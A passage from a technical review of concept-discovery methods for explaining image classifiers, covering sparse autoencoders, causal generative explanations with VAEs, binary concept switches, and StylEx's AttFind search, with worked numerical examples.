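NMF needs non-negative activations, which many newer networks don't have, and it doesn't scale easily to millions of image patches. A sparse autoencoder avoids both problems. Researchers first used sparse autoencoders widely on language models. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes how researchers have since applied them to vision models to look for object parts, textures and other attributes.

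The restriction in this case is that only a few concepts may be active at once, while the dictionary itself can be very large. A small network computes the amounts:

$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\,u + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $a$ is the activation vector of an image patch, ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, and $\hat{a}$ is the reconstruction of $a$. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the concepts. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the entries of $u$, which pushes most of them to zero. Some versions instead keep only the $K$ largest entries.

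In the zebra example, an encoder that copies the first and third activations would recover the NMF solution. But if the dictionary has three entries and only one may be active at a time, the best solution has a separate concept for "stripes in grass". This solution is perfectly sparse and reproduces $A$ exactly, but it does not show that the third crop combines the other two. Sparsity favours combinations that occur often, whether or not people would regard them as single concepts.

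*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with variants of NMF that accept negative activations. On four large vision models, the autoencoders reproduced the activations more accurately for the same number of active concepts. But retraining an autoencoder with a different random seed changed much of its dictionary of concepts.

Vision researchers have done less work on how the concepts affect a classifier's output. *Concept-SAE* (2025) says that the use of sparse autoencoders in vision models "has largely remained passive". *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats each feature as a hypothesis about the model that still needs testing.

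Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a small test of this kind on a ConvNeXt network that distinguished 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. The network's last feature map has 49 positions with 768 activations each. The autoencoder expanded the activations at each position into 8,192 features, and its reconstructions kept 99.8% of the variance. To interpret a feature, Sharma looked at the 50 patches that activated it most.

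Several features corresponded to parts that an aircraft enthusiast would recognise, such as the struts between the wings of biplanes or the windows of business jets. Others were harder to match to a single part. One responded mainly to rear landing gear and sometimes to engines, but only on the Boeing 737. It could be detecting landing gear or one family of aircraft, and the patches alone don't show which.

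Sharma chose eight readable features and tested them in two ways. First, Sharma blurred the image patch where the feature was strongest and compared the effect on the class score with that of blurring a random patch. Second, Sharma set the feature to zero inside the network, rebuilt the activations and ran the rest of the classifier on them. As controls, Sharma suppressed a random feature or rebuilt the activations without suppressing anything, because reconstruction alone can shift the output. Sharma cautiously concludes that the evidence for a prediction is often spread over several regions and several features. A feature can therefore look exactly like "cockpit" and still carry only part of the information the classifier uses to recognize cockpits. Because Sharma hand-picked only eight features, the results don't show how common this is.

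*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) also questions whether concepts are directions. It studies DINO, a vision model that learns without class labels, and proposes that DINO's activations are sums of mixtures. An image patch might combine a point among animals (near "rabbit"), a point among colours (near "brown") and a point among textures (near "fluffy"). Concepts would then be regions with boundaries, and moving too far in the direction of "brown" would produce activations that no longer correspond to any colour. TCAV, NMF and sparse autoencoders cannot represent such a boundary, because they treat a larger amount of a concept as more of the same thing.

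## What do methods find when they fix the form of a concept inside a generative model?

Concepts can also take a fixed form inside a generative model such as a VAE, where each change to a concept produces an image that the classifier can score. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues (2020) defined a concept as a continuous variable that changes independently of the others, while Tran and colleagues (2021) used binary variables.

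### Two groups of sliders

The generator $g$ that O'Shaughnessy and colleagues train builds an image from two groups of numbers. The $K$ causal factors, $\alpha$, should control whatever the classifier responds to. The $L$ non-causal factors, $\beta$, supply the remaining variety, such as the slant of a handwritten digit. Training looks for the generator that maximises

$$C(\alpha, Y) + \lambda\, D\big(p(g(\alpha,\beta)),\, p(X)\big),$$

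where $Y$ is the classifier's output. The first term measures how strongly $\alpha$ influences that output. The second measures how closely the generated images match the real ones, and for a VAE it is the training objective from the first section with its sign reversed. A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on realism.

Realism matters because an explanation that describes an impossible case is useless. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who learns that a negative number of late payments would have secured the loan. Without $D$, the generator could get a high score by producing images that influence the classifier's output but don't resemble the data.

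The true labels appear nowhere in the objective, so a factor that controls a spurious feature can earn as much as any other.

### Why mutual information can stand in for causal influence

For $C$, the method uses *information flow*, a measure that Ay and Polani proposed in 2008:

$$I(\alpha \to Y) = \int p(\alpha) \sum_y p(y \mid do(\alpha)) \log \frac{p(y \mid do(\alpha))}{\int p(\alpha')\, p(y \mid do(\alpha'))\, d\alpha'}\, d\alpha .$$

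The notation $do(\alpha)$ means setting $\alpha$ to a value, regardless of what would normally determine it. For each value, the formula compares the resulting distribution of outputs with the distribution averaged over all values. If setting $\alpha$ makes no difference, the two distributions are the same, the logarithm is 0 and no information flows.

Mutual information has the same formula with $p(y \mid \alpha)$ in place of $p(y \mid do(\alpha))$, so it measures how much we learn about the output by *seeing* $\alpha$. Suppose a classifier outputs "dog" exactly when a photograph is dark. Half of the photographs are dark, and the animals have wide pupils in all the dark photographs and narrow pupils in all the bright ones. Seeing the pupils then lets us predict the output perfectly, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But editing the pupils doesn't change the output, so the information flow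 is 0.

The two measures disagree here because the light affects both the pupils and the output. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' model has no such common cause, because it draws $\alpha$ at random, independently of $\beta$, and no other variable influences $\alpha$. The images in which $\alpha$ happens to equal 2 therefore have the same distribution as the images in which someone has set it to 2. So $p(y \mid do(\alpha))$ equals $p(y \mid \alpha)$, and the information flow equals the mutual information $I(\alpha; Y)$.

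The proof is sound, but it applies to the model's factors, which are independent because the prior makes them so. Pupil size and lighting are not independent in the photographs, so a generator that matches the data can't give each of them a separate slider. One slider will probably have to combine dark rooms with wide pupils. Moving it causes the classifier's output to change, but we can't tell from this whether the classifier uses the light or the pupils. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues point out that the causal reading depends on their modelling decisions, and that mutual information is in general a measure of correlation.

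We can also write the score as

$$I(\alpha; Y) = H(Y) - \mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\big[H(Y \mid \alpha)\big],$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. The second term is the uncertainty about the output that remains once $\alpha$ is fixed and $\beta$ varies. If $\beta$ also moves the output, more uncertainty remains and the score falls. This is how the objective discourages the non-causal factors from controlling anything the classifier uses, although it never mentions them directly.

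Because the score averages over $\beta$, it can miss concepts that matter only in combination. Take the exclusive-or classifier from the previous section, which outputs "yes" if exactly one of two properties is present, and suppose each property is present half the time. If one property belongs to $\alpha$ and the other to $\beta$, fixing $\alpha$ leaves "yes" and "no" equally likely, so the score is 0. If both belong to $\alpha$, the score is 1 bit, because the method scores all the causal factors together. Scoring each factor separately and adding the results would still give 0. The method can therefore find such concepts if it has enough causal factors to hold them all.

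The integral has no simple solution, so the program estimates it by sampling. In the main image experiments, each training step drew 100 values of $\alpha$ and 25 values of $\beta$ for each of them, and ran the resulting 2,500 images through the classifier.

### How many concepts?

The user has to choose $K$, $L$ and $\lambda$. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues give a procedure for this:

1. Train only for realism, with no causal factors, and add non-causal factors until the images stop improving. This fixes the total number of factors.
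2. Turn one non-causal factor into a causal one, then raise $\lambda$ until the images are about as realistic as they were in the first step.
3. Repeat the second step until the causal influence stops growing, and keep the settings from just before that point.

For a classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 8s, the procedure selected eight factors, only one of them causal, and $\lambda = 0.05$. The idea is sensible because the first step measures how much the images vary, and the later steps measure how much of that variation the classifier uses.

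The procedure leaves key definitions to the user. Verhoeven, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Replication Study of 'Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers'*, found that the original code did not include the procedure and that the paper did not define words such as "plateaus" and "approaches", so they had to choose their own definitions. For example, they counted a quantity as having reached a plateau when the next step reversed its trend, and they accepted a realism score within 5% of the target. Someone with a stricter definition could find a different number of concepts for the same classifier. The search is also slow because each setting requires a new round of training.

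### Classifiers simple enough to check by hand

Before turning to images, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues worked out what their objective finds in a case where the right answer is known. They assumed that the data $x$ come from a normal distribution equally wide in every direction, and that the classifier outputs "yes" with probability $\sigma(a^{\top}x)$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The classifier's answer therefore changes along the direction of the vector $a$. The generator is also linear and adds three terms: $\alpha$ times a vector $w_\alpha$, a mixture of the columns of a matrix $W_\beta$, and noise of variance $s$.

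With one causal factor, and with the cumulative normal curve as $\sigma$, the probability of "yes" for a given $\alpha$ is

$$p(Y = 1 \mid \alpha) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\alpha\; a^{\top} w_\alpha}{\sqrt{1 + \|W_\beta^{\top} a\|^2 + s\|a\|^2}}\right).$$

The further this probability is from one half, the less uncertainty remains. The numerator is largest when $w_\alpha$ points along $a$, and the denominator is smallest when every column of $W_\beta$ is at right angles to $a$. So the causal factor aligns exactly with the direction the classifier uses, and the other factors have no effect on the output. Directions at right angles to each other also optimize the realism term, so the two terms don't conflict and the result holds for any $\lambda$ above 0.

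This is good evidence for faithfulness, but a faithful factor may still combine features that a person would name separately. Suppose the two coordinates of $x$ are pupil size and ear length, and the classifier gives them equal weight. The single causal factor then enlarges the pupils and the ears together, while the non-causal factor enlarges one and shrinks the other. The causal factor describes the decision criterion perfectly, but someone who wants "pupils" and "ears" as separate concepts still has to split it into the two.

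A second test used a classifier that outputs "yes" only when two separate conditions hold, and a generator with two causal factors and no others. The terms of the objective conflict in this case. The influence term is optimized when both factors point halfway between the two conditions, where the output changes most, whereas the realism term is optimized when the factors are at right angles. With a small $\lambda$, the user gets two nearly identical sliders, each of which changes both conditions at once. With a larger $\lambda$, the sliders become more distinct. The number of distinct changes the user sees therefore depends on $\lambda$, which is not a property of the classifier.

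### Digits and clothes

The image experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. Both contain images of 28 × 28 pixels. The classifier for 3s and 8s was a small network with 99.6% accuracy.

Its one causal factor controlled the loops that distinguish an 8 from a 3. Changing this factor turned one digit into the other and changed the classifier's answer, while the thickness and slant of the writing stayed the same. The seven non-causal factors altered features such as thickness and slant without affecting the answer, a distinction that a heatmap can't show.

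A classifier for 1s, 4s and 9s needed two causal factors. Changing one in small steps closed the left branch of a 4 into the loop of a 9, while the stem stayed still. In this case, it is easy to see and describe what the classifier responds to.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues ran a more quantitative test on pictures of clothes. The classifier told T-shirts, dresses and coats apart with 95.2% accuracy, and the procedure chose two causal and four non-causal factors. The researchers encoded each validation picture, replaced one factor with a random value, rebuilt the picture and classified it again. Randomising a causal factor clearly lowered accuracy, while randomising a non-causal one had a negligible effect. This is a better test than covering part of a picture with grey because the altered pictures still look like clothes.

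O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also calculated how much of the classifier's behaviour the two causal factors explain. The mutual information between the factors and the classifier's output was 1.03 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the maximum for three classes is $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ nats. Knowing the factors therefore leaves at most about 0.07 nats, or 0.10 bits, of uncertainty about the output. The error rate of the best possible guess is at most half the remaining uncertainty in bits, so someone who knew only the factors could predict the output with an error rate below 5%. The researchers conclude that the factors explain at least 95% of the classifier's behaviour.

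That figure resembles the completeness score from the previous section and has a similar limitation, because it is calculated on images the VAE generates, which may leave out details of real ones. If the classifier relied on a fine weave that the VAE smooths away, the factors could predict the classifier's answers on generated images very well without capturing the weave. The size of the VAE matters for the same reason. When O'Shaughnessy and colleagues shrank the VAE's layers from 64 filters to 8, the factors still roughly separated what the classifier used from what it ignored, but the generated clothes no longer looked much like the training images.

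The VAE can learn from any dataset, including one the classifier has never seen, but the explanation covers only properties that vary in that dataset. For example, an auditor of a skin-cancer classifier who trained the VAE on photographs without surgical markings would get no factor for the markings.

A high score also doesn't mean that the factors make sense to people. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues do not generally expect the factors to correspond to meaningful properties, and they leave better ways of conveying what a factor controls to future work. They did not test whether people could name the factors. They also warn that an explanation built from neural networks, which are hard to understand themselves, may give false assurance that a classifier is fair.

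Verhoeven and colleagues replicated the work as a university course project, rewriting most of the code, and confirmed the main claims on the same images of digits and clothes. They then tried the method on a classifier of film reviews, where it failed to separate causal from non-causal factors, which they attributed to the difficulty of fine-tuning the model. The VAE for text was hard to train, and training it while estimating the mutual information would have taken too much computation, so they trained it separately first. The failure may therefore be due more to the difficulty of using VAEs for text than to the objective. Still, both sets of successful results come from tiny greyscale images that a small VAE can reproduce well.

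### From sliders to switches

People often explain a classification by listing what is there and what is missing. A continuous variable doesn't quite fit this kind of explanation, because it has no value that means "absent". Tran and colleagues therefore build presence and absence into the generator.

Their model has three kinds of latent variable. A binary switch $\gamma_i$ is 1 if concept $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. A concept-specific variant $\alpha_i$ says what the concept looks like when present, such as how long a stroke is. (In O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' notation, $\alpha$ stood for the causal factors, a role that now belongs to $\gamma$.) The global variants $\beta$ describe the whole image, for example the thickness of the pen. The generator receives only the product of each switch and its variant:

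$$x = g(\gamma_1\alpha_1, \dots, \gamma_M\alpha_M, \beta).$$

If $\gamma_i = 0$, the product is 0 whatever $\alpha_i$ is, so an absent stroke can't have a length. If $\gamma_i = 1$, the product is $\alpha_i$, and the generator can draw the stroke in many ways. Without the variants, each switch could produce only one version of its stroke, and the model would need a new switch for every way of writing it. The global variants account for differences in handwriting, so the model doesn't need switches for them.

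Training minimises a loss with three parts, which we can write as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}} - \lambda_1 I(\gamma; Y) + \lambda_2 R .$$

The first part favors realistic images and the second favors switches that influence the classifier, much as in the earlier method. The third, $R$, contains the user's own requirements for a readable concept.

### Strokes that occur together

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues needed independent factors so that mutual information would equal information flow, but real concepts are rarely independent. In their main experiment, Tran and colleagues used the letters A to F from EMNIST, which extends MNIST to handwritten letters, and found three concepts: a bottom stroke, a middle stroke and a right stroke. The plain capital forms of these letters combine the strokes as follows.

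| Letter | Bottom stroke | Middle stroke | Right stroke |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | yes | yes |
| B | yes | yes | yes |
| C | yes | no | no |
| D | yes | no | yes |
| E | yes | yes | no |
| F | no | yes | no |

Each letter has its own combination, so three switches are enough to tell all six apart. But the strokes aren't independent. Every letter without a bottom stroke has a middle stroke, so two of the eight possible combinations belong to no letter. If each switch were set independently, with equal chances of on and off, a quarter of the generated images would have one of those two combinations.

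A smaller example shows how this distorts the score. Suppose two strokes always occur together, in half of the images, and the classifier outputs "E" exactly when both are present. Both switches are then on half the time and off otherwise, and the classifier outputs "E" in half the cases, so its output has an entropy of 1 bit. Because the switches completely determine the output, their mutual information with it is also 1 bit.

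Now calculate the same quantity as if the switches were independent fair coins. Both are on in only a quarter of the cases, so the entropy of the output is

$$-\tfrac14 \log_2 \tfrac14 - \tfrac34 \log_2 \tfrac34 \approx 0.81 \text{ bits}.$$

The switches still determine the output, so the mutual information is 0.81 bits. The classifier and the strokes are the same as before. The score is lower only because the calculation includes images with only one of the two strokes, which never occur.

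An incorrect prior can also change which concepts score highest in training. A single switch that adds or removes both strokes would be on half the time and would score 1 bit. Two correct switches would score only 0.81 bits if the prior assumes they are independent, but would match the single switch's score under the true prior.

Tran and colleagues therefore estimate how often each combination of switches occurs and use that estimate when they calculate causal influence. This lets the switches correlate and removes an unfair penalty on separate strokes. In the extreme example, though, it gives no reason to prefer separate strokes, because none of the images can be used to tell the two strokes apart.

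Allowing correlation also weakens the causal interpretation of a single switch. If we treat all the switches as one set and draw the set independently of everything else, setting them still has the same effect as seeing them, and the earlier proof holds. It fails for one switch at a time. In the example, seeing that the first stroke is present tells us that the second is too, so the first switch alone has a mutual information of 1 bit with the output. But if someone sets the first switch and leaves the second to chance, turning it on produces an "E" only half the time, and turning it off never does. The information flow is

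$$0.81 - \big(\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 0\big) = 0.31 \text{ bits}.$$

To learn what one switch does, we therefore have to flip it and look at the output.

### What happens when a switch flips

Tran and colleagues measure each concept's effect by turning it on or off in an image, generating the edited image and classifying it again. For each pair of classes $u$ and $v$, this gives the share of images that move from $u$ to $v$. The *total transition effect* is the sum of these shares. The sum has to leave out images that stay in the same class, because otherwise the total would be the same for every concept, even one with no effect.

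The individual transitions are more informative than the total. According to the table, removing the bottom stroke should turn an E into an F and a B into an A, and adding a right stroke should turn a C into a D. If a classifier's answers changed this way, a user could say that it calls a letter "E" because the letter has a bottom and a middle stroke and no right stroke. The user could try flipping each of these strokes to check that explanation.

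Some flips produce images that are not letters. A D without its bottom stroke is none of the six letters, but the classifier still has to assign it to one of them. Such transitions show how the classifier behaves on unfamiliar images and may be weak evidence of how it recognises a D.

Tran and colleagues also compared the estimated prior with independent switches over ten training runs, and the estimated prior did better. However, they scored the consistency of the discovered concepts on only the best four runs. Someone who trains the model once, on a classifier whose concepts are unknown, may not get a run as good as those four.

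### A large effect does not make a concept readable

Suppose a classifier has to distinguish two letters that occur equally often. A switch that turns an F into an E and back by adding or removing a single stroke has 1 bit of mutual information with the classifier's output. So does a switch that replaces the whole letter with an unrelated one. Mutual information depends on how often the switch is on and how the classifier responds, not on how much of the image changes.

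The second switch is useless as an explanation, because it only shows that the classifier outputs "E" for a picture of an E. Making the generator more realistic doesn't help, since the replacement letter already looks real.

The loss therefore has a third part, the interpretability regularisers, which let users specify what they expect a concept to look like. One of them requires a flip to either add pixels or remove them, but not both. A missing stroke can satisfy this because turning the switch on only adds ink. Replacing one letter with another usually can't, because it removes ink in some places and adds it in others.

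When Tran and colleagues trained without the regularisers, the switches could still have a large effect on the classifier, but the concepts became harder to interpret. The second part of the loss thus ensures that a concept affects the classifier, and the third makes it much easier to interpret.

The regulariser also limits what the method can find. Straightening a curved stroke removes ink along the curve and adds it along the line, so training penalises a switch for "curved" even if the classifier relies on curvature. The method returns strokes partly because the regulariser encodes the user's expectation that concepts will be something like strokes. Nobody has to label a stroke, but this expectation about the *form* of an answer partly replaces the labelled examples used in TCAV.

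The rule about adding or removing pixels is specific to greyscale images. In the EMNIST pictures, a pixel's brightness shows how much ink is there, but a colour photograph has no such quantity. Putting glasses on a face darkens the pixels along the frame and brightens those where the lenses reflect light, and turning brown fur grey raises some colour values more than others. Applying the method to photographs would require another way to describe a small, readable change.

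### Attempts on photographs

Nobody appears to have extended Tran and colleagues' switches, with their variants and regularisers, to natural photographs. *Structural Causality-based Generalizable Concept Discovery Models* (2024) takes a related approach, using a VAE to learn independent factors and then learning task-specific concepts as effects of those factors. Two concepts that share a cause can correlate even though the factors are independent. But its experiments use D-sprites and Shapes3D, artificial datasets of simple shapes with known generative factors.

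Two other models work with photographs of celebrities' faces from the CelebA dataset, though on somewhat different tasks. *Discond-VAE* (2020) separates a discrete class from continuous factors, some specific to one class and others shared by all. On MNIST, one class-specific factor controlled the ring in a handwritten 2, much as Tran and colleagues' variants control the look of a particular stroke. On CelebA, a shared factor changed the brightness of faces in both classes. A class-specific factor changed faces from female to male in one class and produced only irrelevant variation in the other. These factors describe how the images vary, and a classifier trained on the same faces need not use any of them.

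*Latent Space Explanation by Intervention* (Gat, Lorberbom and colleagues, 2021) explains a classifier using a VAE with discrete latent variables. The VAE learns to reproduce the activations in the classifier's last layer instead of the image. Gat and colleagues change the discrete code until the predicted class changes, and a separate model turns the original and altered activations into pictures for comparison. On CelebA, they used this method to show biases in the data and suggest changes that would alter them. Because the VAE reproduces activations, the discrete code doesn't have to describe every detail of a face. However, the method needs access to the inside of the classifier, and the pictures depend on how well the separate model translates activations into faces.

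## How does StylEx search a GAN for the attributes that change a classifier's output?

Small VAEs can reproduce digits and clothes, but explaining a classifier of faces or animals requires a generator that can produce realistic images of them. StylEx uses StyleGAN2 for this. It first trains the generator with the help of the classifier. A search called AttFind then edits the StyleSpace coordinates one at a time and keeps those that change the classifier's output. These coordinates are StylEx's "attributes".

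### Finding controls without a classifier

Researchers could already find recognisable controls in a trained GAN. In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) drew many random vectors $z$, computed the intermediate vector $w$ for each, and used PCA to find the directions in which $w$ varies most. In a StyleGAN2 trained on faces, the first few directions controlled large changes such as gender expression and head rotation, sometimes both at once. When they applied one of these mixed directions only to the first three layers of the generator, it rotated the head with little other change.

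Other edits still changed two attributes at once. Making a car "sportier" also moved it to an open road, and rotating a dog often opened its mouth, perhaps because the two occur together in portraits of dogs. If a classifier responds to open mouths, the rotation edit will make pose appear to matter.

*Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space* (2020) learns the directions instead of calculating them. A second network compares each image with a shifted version and predicts which shift produced the difference. Training therefore favors directions whose effects are easy to tell apart.

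These methods describe what the generator can vary, but a classifier may ignore most of it. Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues (2021) point out in *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space* that the directions also don't necessarily match what people notice.

Wu and colleagues came closer to explaining a label by comparing images known to have it with images known to lack it, and looking for the StyleSpace coordinates whose values differed most between the two groups. Applied to cats and dogs, the method finds differences between the two groups of pictures, but a given classifier may use only a few of them. Lang and colleagues used this method as their baseline but acknowledged that it was never meant to explain a classifier.

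### Why an ordinary StyleGAN2 is not enough

An ordinary GAN learns to generate images that its discriminator classifies as real. A realistic image can show a healthy retina, so the generator can succeed without producing signs of disease. This happened when Lang and colleagues trained a generator on retinal images without using the classifier, which detects diabetic macular oedema (DME), a swelling of the central retina. All the generated images fell into the "healthy" class. Searching such a generator's coordinates can't show what makes the classifier predict disease.

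StylEx therefore brings the classifier $C$ into the generator's training in two ways. The first is conditioning, which means giving the generator the classifier's output as an extra input. An encoder $E$ turns a photograph $x$ into a vector $w = E(x)$, and StylEx appends $C(x)$ to it. If $w$ has 512 numbers and the classifier has two classes, the combined vector has 514. Each StyleSpace coordinate is a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant:

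$$s_j = a_j^{\top} E(x) + b_j^{\top} C(x) + c_j .$$

The weights $a_j$ and $b_j$ and the constant $c_j$ are learned during training. Because each coordinate can now depend directly on the classifier's output, Lang and colleagues expect more of them to control attributes that affect the decision.

The second is a loss that compares the classifier's output on the original photograph with its output on the generated copy. This comparison is possible only because the encoder links each generated image to a particular photograph. The encoder also lets the method explain real photographs, not just generated ones.

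### What each part of the loss does

The training loss has four parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} .$$

The adversarial loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ keeps the images realistic by training the generator against a discriminator, as is standard for GANs. The path regularisation $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$, taken from StyleGAN2, encourages steps of the same size in latent space to change the image by about the same amount, so that a small step doesn't produce a very different image.

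The reconstruction loss makes the generated image $x'$ resemble the photograph:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \|x' - x\|_1 + \mathrm{LPIPS}(x, x') + \|E(x') - E(x)\|_1 .$$

The first term adds up the differences between pixels. The second, LPIPS, compares the activations of a separate network on the two images, which matches human judgements of similarity better than comparing pixels does. The third requires the encoder to give nearly the same vector for the copy as for the original. The published formula adds the three terms without weights, but *[Re] Explaining in Style* (van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues, 2022), an attempt to reproduce the work, reports that Lang and colleagues gave the second and third terms a weight of only 0.1.

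The classifier loss is the KL divergence between the classifier's probabilities for the copy and for the original:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[C(x') \,\|\, C(x)\big].$$

Suppose the classifier gives a scan a 90% probability of disease because of a few small deposits on the retina. If the generator leaves them out and the probability for the copy falls to 10%, the classifier loss is

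$$0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.9} + 0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx 1.76 .$$

If the generator draws the deposits and the probability is 85%, the loss is only about 0.01. If the deposits cover a thousandth of the picture, the pixel differences are nearly the same for both copies. The classifier loss therefore makes the generator learn small details that it could omit under the other losses.

However, this loss compares only the classifier's outputs, so the generator could replace one sign of disease with another that leads to the same probability. Only the reconstruction loss discourages this.

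### AttFind, step by step

AttFind explains one target class at a time. For the target "dog", it starts with photographs that the classifier does not label "dog". It raises and lowers every coordinate $s$ of every photograph $x$, generates the edited image $\tilde{x}$ and records the effect

$$\Delta[x, s, d] = C_y(\tilde{x}) - C_y(x),$$

where $d$ is the direction of the edit and $y$ is the target class. Here $C_y$ is the logit for "dog", the raw score that the classifier later converts into a probability. If the "cat" logit stays the same, adding 1.2 to the "dog" logit multiplies the odds of "dog" by $e^{1.2} \approx 3.3$, which takes a picture from 10% to 27%.

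The search then repeats these steps:

1. Average the effects of each coordinate and direction over the remaining photographs.
2. Discard any coordinate that raises the average score in both directions.
3. Select the coordinate and direction with the largest average effect.
4. Remove every photograph on which the selected edit raised the score by more than a threshold $t$.

According to the paper's text, AttFind stops when it has found the desired number of coordinates, $M$, or when no photographs are left. Read literally, the pseudocode stops only when both conditions are met, so it would continue past $M$ coordinates if any photographs remained. The example below follows the text.

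This example uses four photographs of cats, with "dog" as the target, a threshold of 0.5, $M = 2$ and a generator with only three coordinates. Lowering $s_1$ or $s_2$ reduces the "dog" score, so the table omits those edits.

| Edit | Cat 1 | Cat 2 | Cat 3 | Cat 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise $s_1$ | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Raise $s_2$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| Raise $s_3$ | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
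| Lower $s_3$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

Raising $s_3$ has the largest average effect, but lowering it also raises the score, so AttFind discards it and selects $s_1$ instead. Raising $s_1$ adds more than 0.5 to the score for cats 1 and 2, so AttFind counts both as explained and removes them.

In the second round, only cats 3 and 4 count, so the average for $s_2$ is now $(0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6$. $s_3$ is still ruled out. AttFind selects $s_2$ and removes cat 3. Cat 4 gained only 0.3, so it remains unexplained when AttFind stops, having selected its two coordinates.

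A photograph can count as explained even if its predicted class doesn't change. If cat 1 started at a 10% probability of "dog", raising $s_1$ increases that probability to 27%, and the classifier still classifies it as a cat.

Removing photographs helps AttFind avoid finding the same thing twice. Suppose a fourth coordinate does almost the same as $s_1$ and adds 1.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1 when raised. Its average over all four cats is 0.5, so a simple ranking would put it second. After AttFind removes cats 1 and 2, that average drops to 0.1 and AttFind picks $s_2$ instead. If the threshold were 1.5, all four cats would stay and the near-duplicate would come second.

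Discarding $s_3$ may leave out a property that the classifier uses. For example, $s_3$ might control a proportion with a typical value in cats, such as the distance between the eyes, so that any departure from that value makes the picture look less like a cat. The classifier would then respond to the property even though there is no single direction of change to report, such as "larger pupils".

The rule also fails for the exclusive-or classifier from the earlier sections, which outputs "yes" if exactly one of two properties is present. The images it labels "no" have either both properties or neither. Adding the first property raises the score of the images with neither, and removing it raises the score of the images with both. Moving the coordinate that controls this property in either direction therefore raises the average score, so AttFind discards the coordinate even though the output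 depends on the property.

With 9,088 coordinates and 250 photographs, the search would need to generate about 4.5 million edited images. Lang and colleagues worked at 256 × 256 pixels, which requires fewer coordinates. Because every edit starts from the original photograph and changes a single coordinate, the program can calculate all the effects once and reuse them in each round.

### Explaining a single photograph

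AttFind's averages describe a class, but a user may want to know why the classifier made a particular decision. Lang and colleagues offer two strategies for this.

*Independent* selection tries each discovered coordinate on the photograph separately and returns the ones with the largest effects. For one face that the classifier perceived as old, the five strongest coordinates differed from those with the largest average effect. Testing coordinates separately doesn't filter out near-duplicates. When van de Geijn and colleagues tried this strategy, their top five for one face included both "white hair" and "shiny white hair".

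*Subset* selection searches for a combination of edits that changes the decision. It makes the most influential edit first, tries the remaining coordinates on the edited picture, adds the most influential of those, and repeats until the predicted class changes. Ten coordinates have 1,024 possible subsets, but this procedure tries at most $10 + 9 + \dots + 1 = 55$ edits. For a leaf classified as sick, three edits that each had a small effect together changed the prediction to "healthy". The procedure can miss two edits that work only together, because neither has much effect alone.

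### What the search found

Lang and colleagues tested StylEx on seven classifiers, each at least 95% accurate. Three distinguished cats from dogs, healthy leaves from sick ones, and retinas with diabetic macular edema (DME) from those without it. The other four classified wild cats by species, faces by perceived gender, faces by perceived age, and birds into 200 species.

For cats and dogs, the coordinates corresponded to features such as an open or closed mouth, the shape of the eyes, and pointed or folded ears. The project page of *Explaining in Style* names the top two coordinates for the retina classifier "exudates" and "cotton wool", and the top two for the leaf classifier "base leaf color" and "rotten apex". Several of these match known signs of disease. The researchers took the top coordinates directly from AttFind instead of hand-picking them, but people supplied the names. The examples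 use images on which the edits had a strong effect, so they show each coordinate at its clearest.

Opening the mouth in these pictures raises this classifier's "dog" score. Lang and Mosseri (2022), in *Introducing StylEx*, suggest that a viewer might conclude from this that "dogs are more likely to have their mouth open than cats", but the edit doesn't show that.

### How often the edits change the prediction

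Lang and colleagues tested whether a few coordinates are enough to change a classifier's decision by editing up to ten coordinates in each of 1,000 randomly chosen images. They measured the flip rate, which is the share of images whose predicted class changed. They compared StylEx with two methods that used an ordinary StyleGAN2, one selecting coordinates with AttFind and the other with Wu and colleagues' method.

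| Classifier | StylEx | AttFind, ordinary StyleGAN2 | Wu and colleagues' selection, ordinary StyleGAN2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinas | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |
| Wild cats | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Cats and dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |

For faces, nearly all the improvement comes from AttFind. Involving the classifier in the generator's training raises the flip rate for perceived age by only nine images in 1,000, which could be chance. An ordinary generator apparently already represents what these two classifiers use, and the hard part is finding the right coordinates.

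Training the generator with the classifier makes a big difference for leaves and retinas, whose classes differ in small, local details that an ordinary generator is likely to miss. The difference is largest for retinas because the ordinary generator produced only healthy-looking ones. The comparison removes the conditioning and the classifier loss together, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

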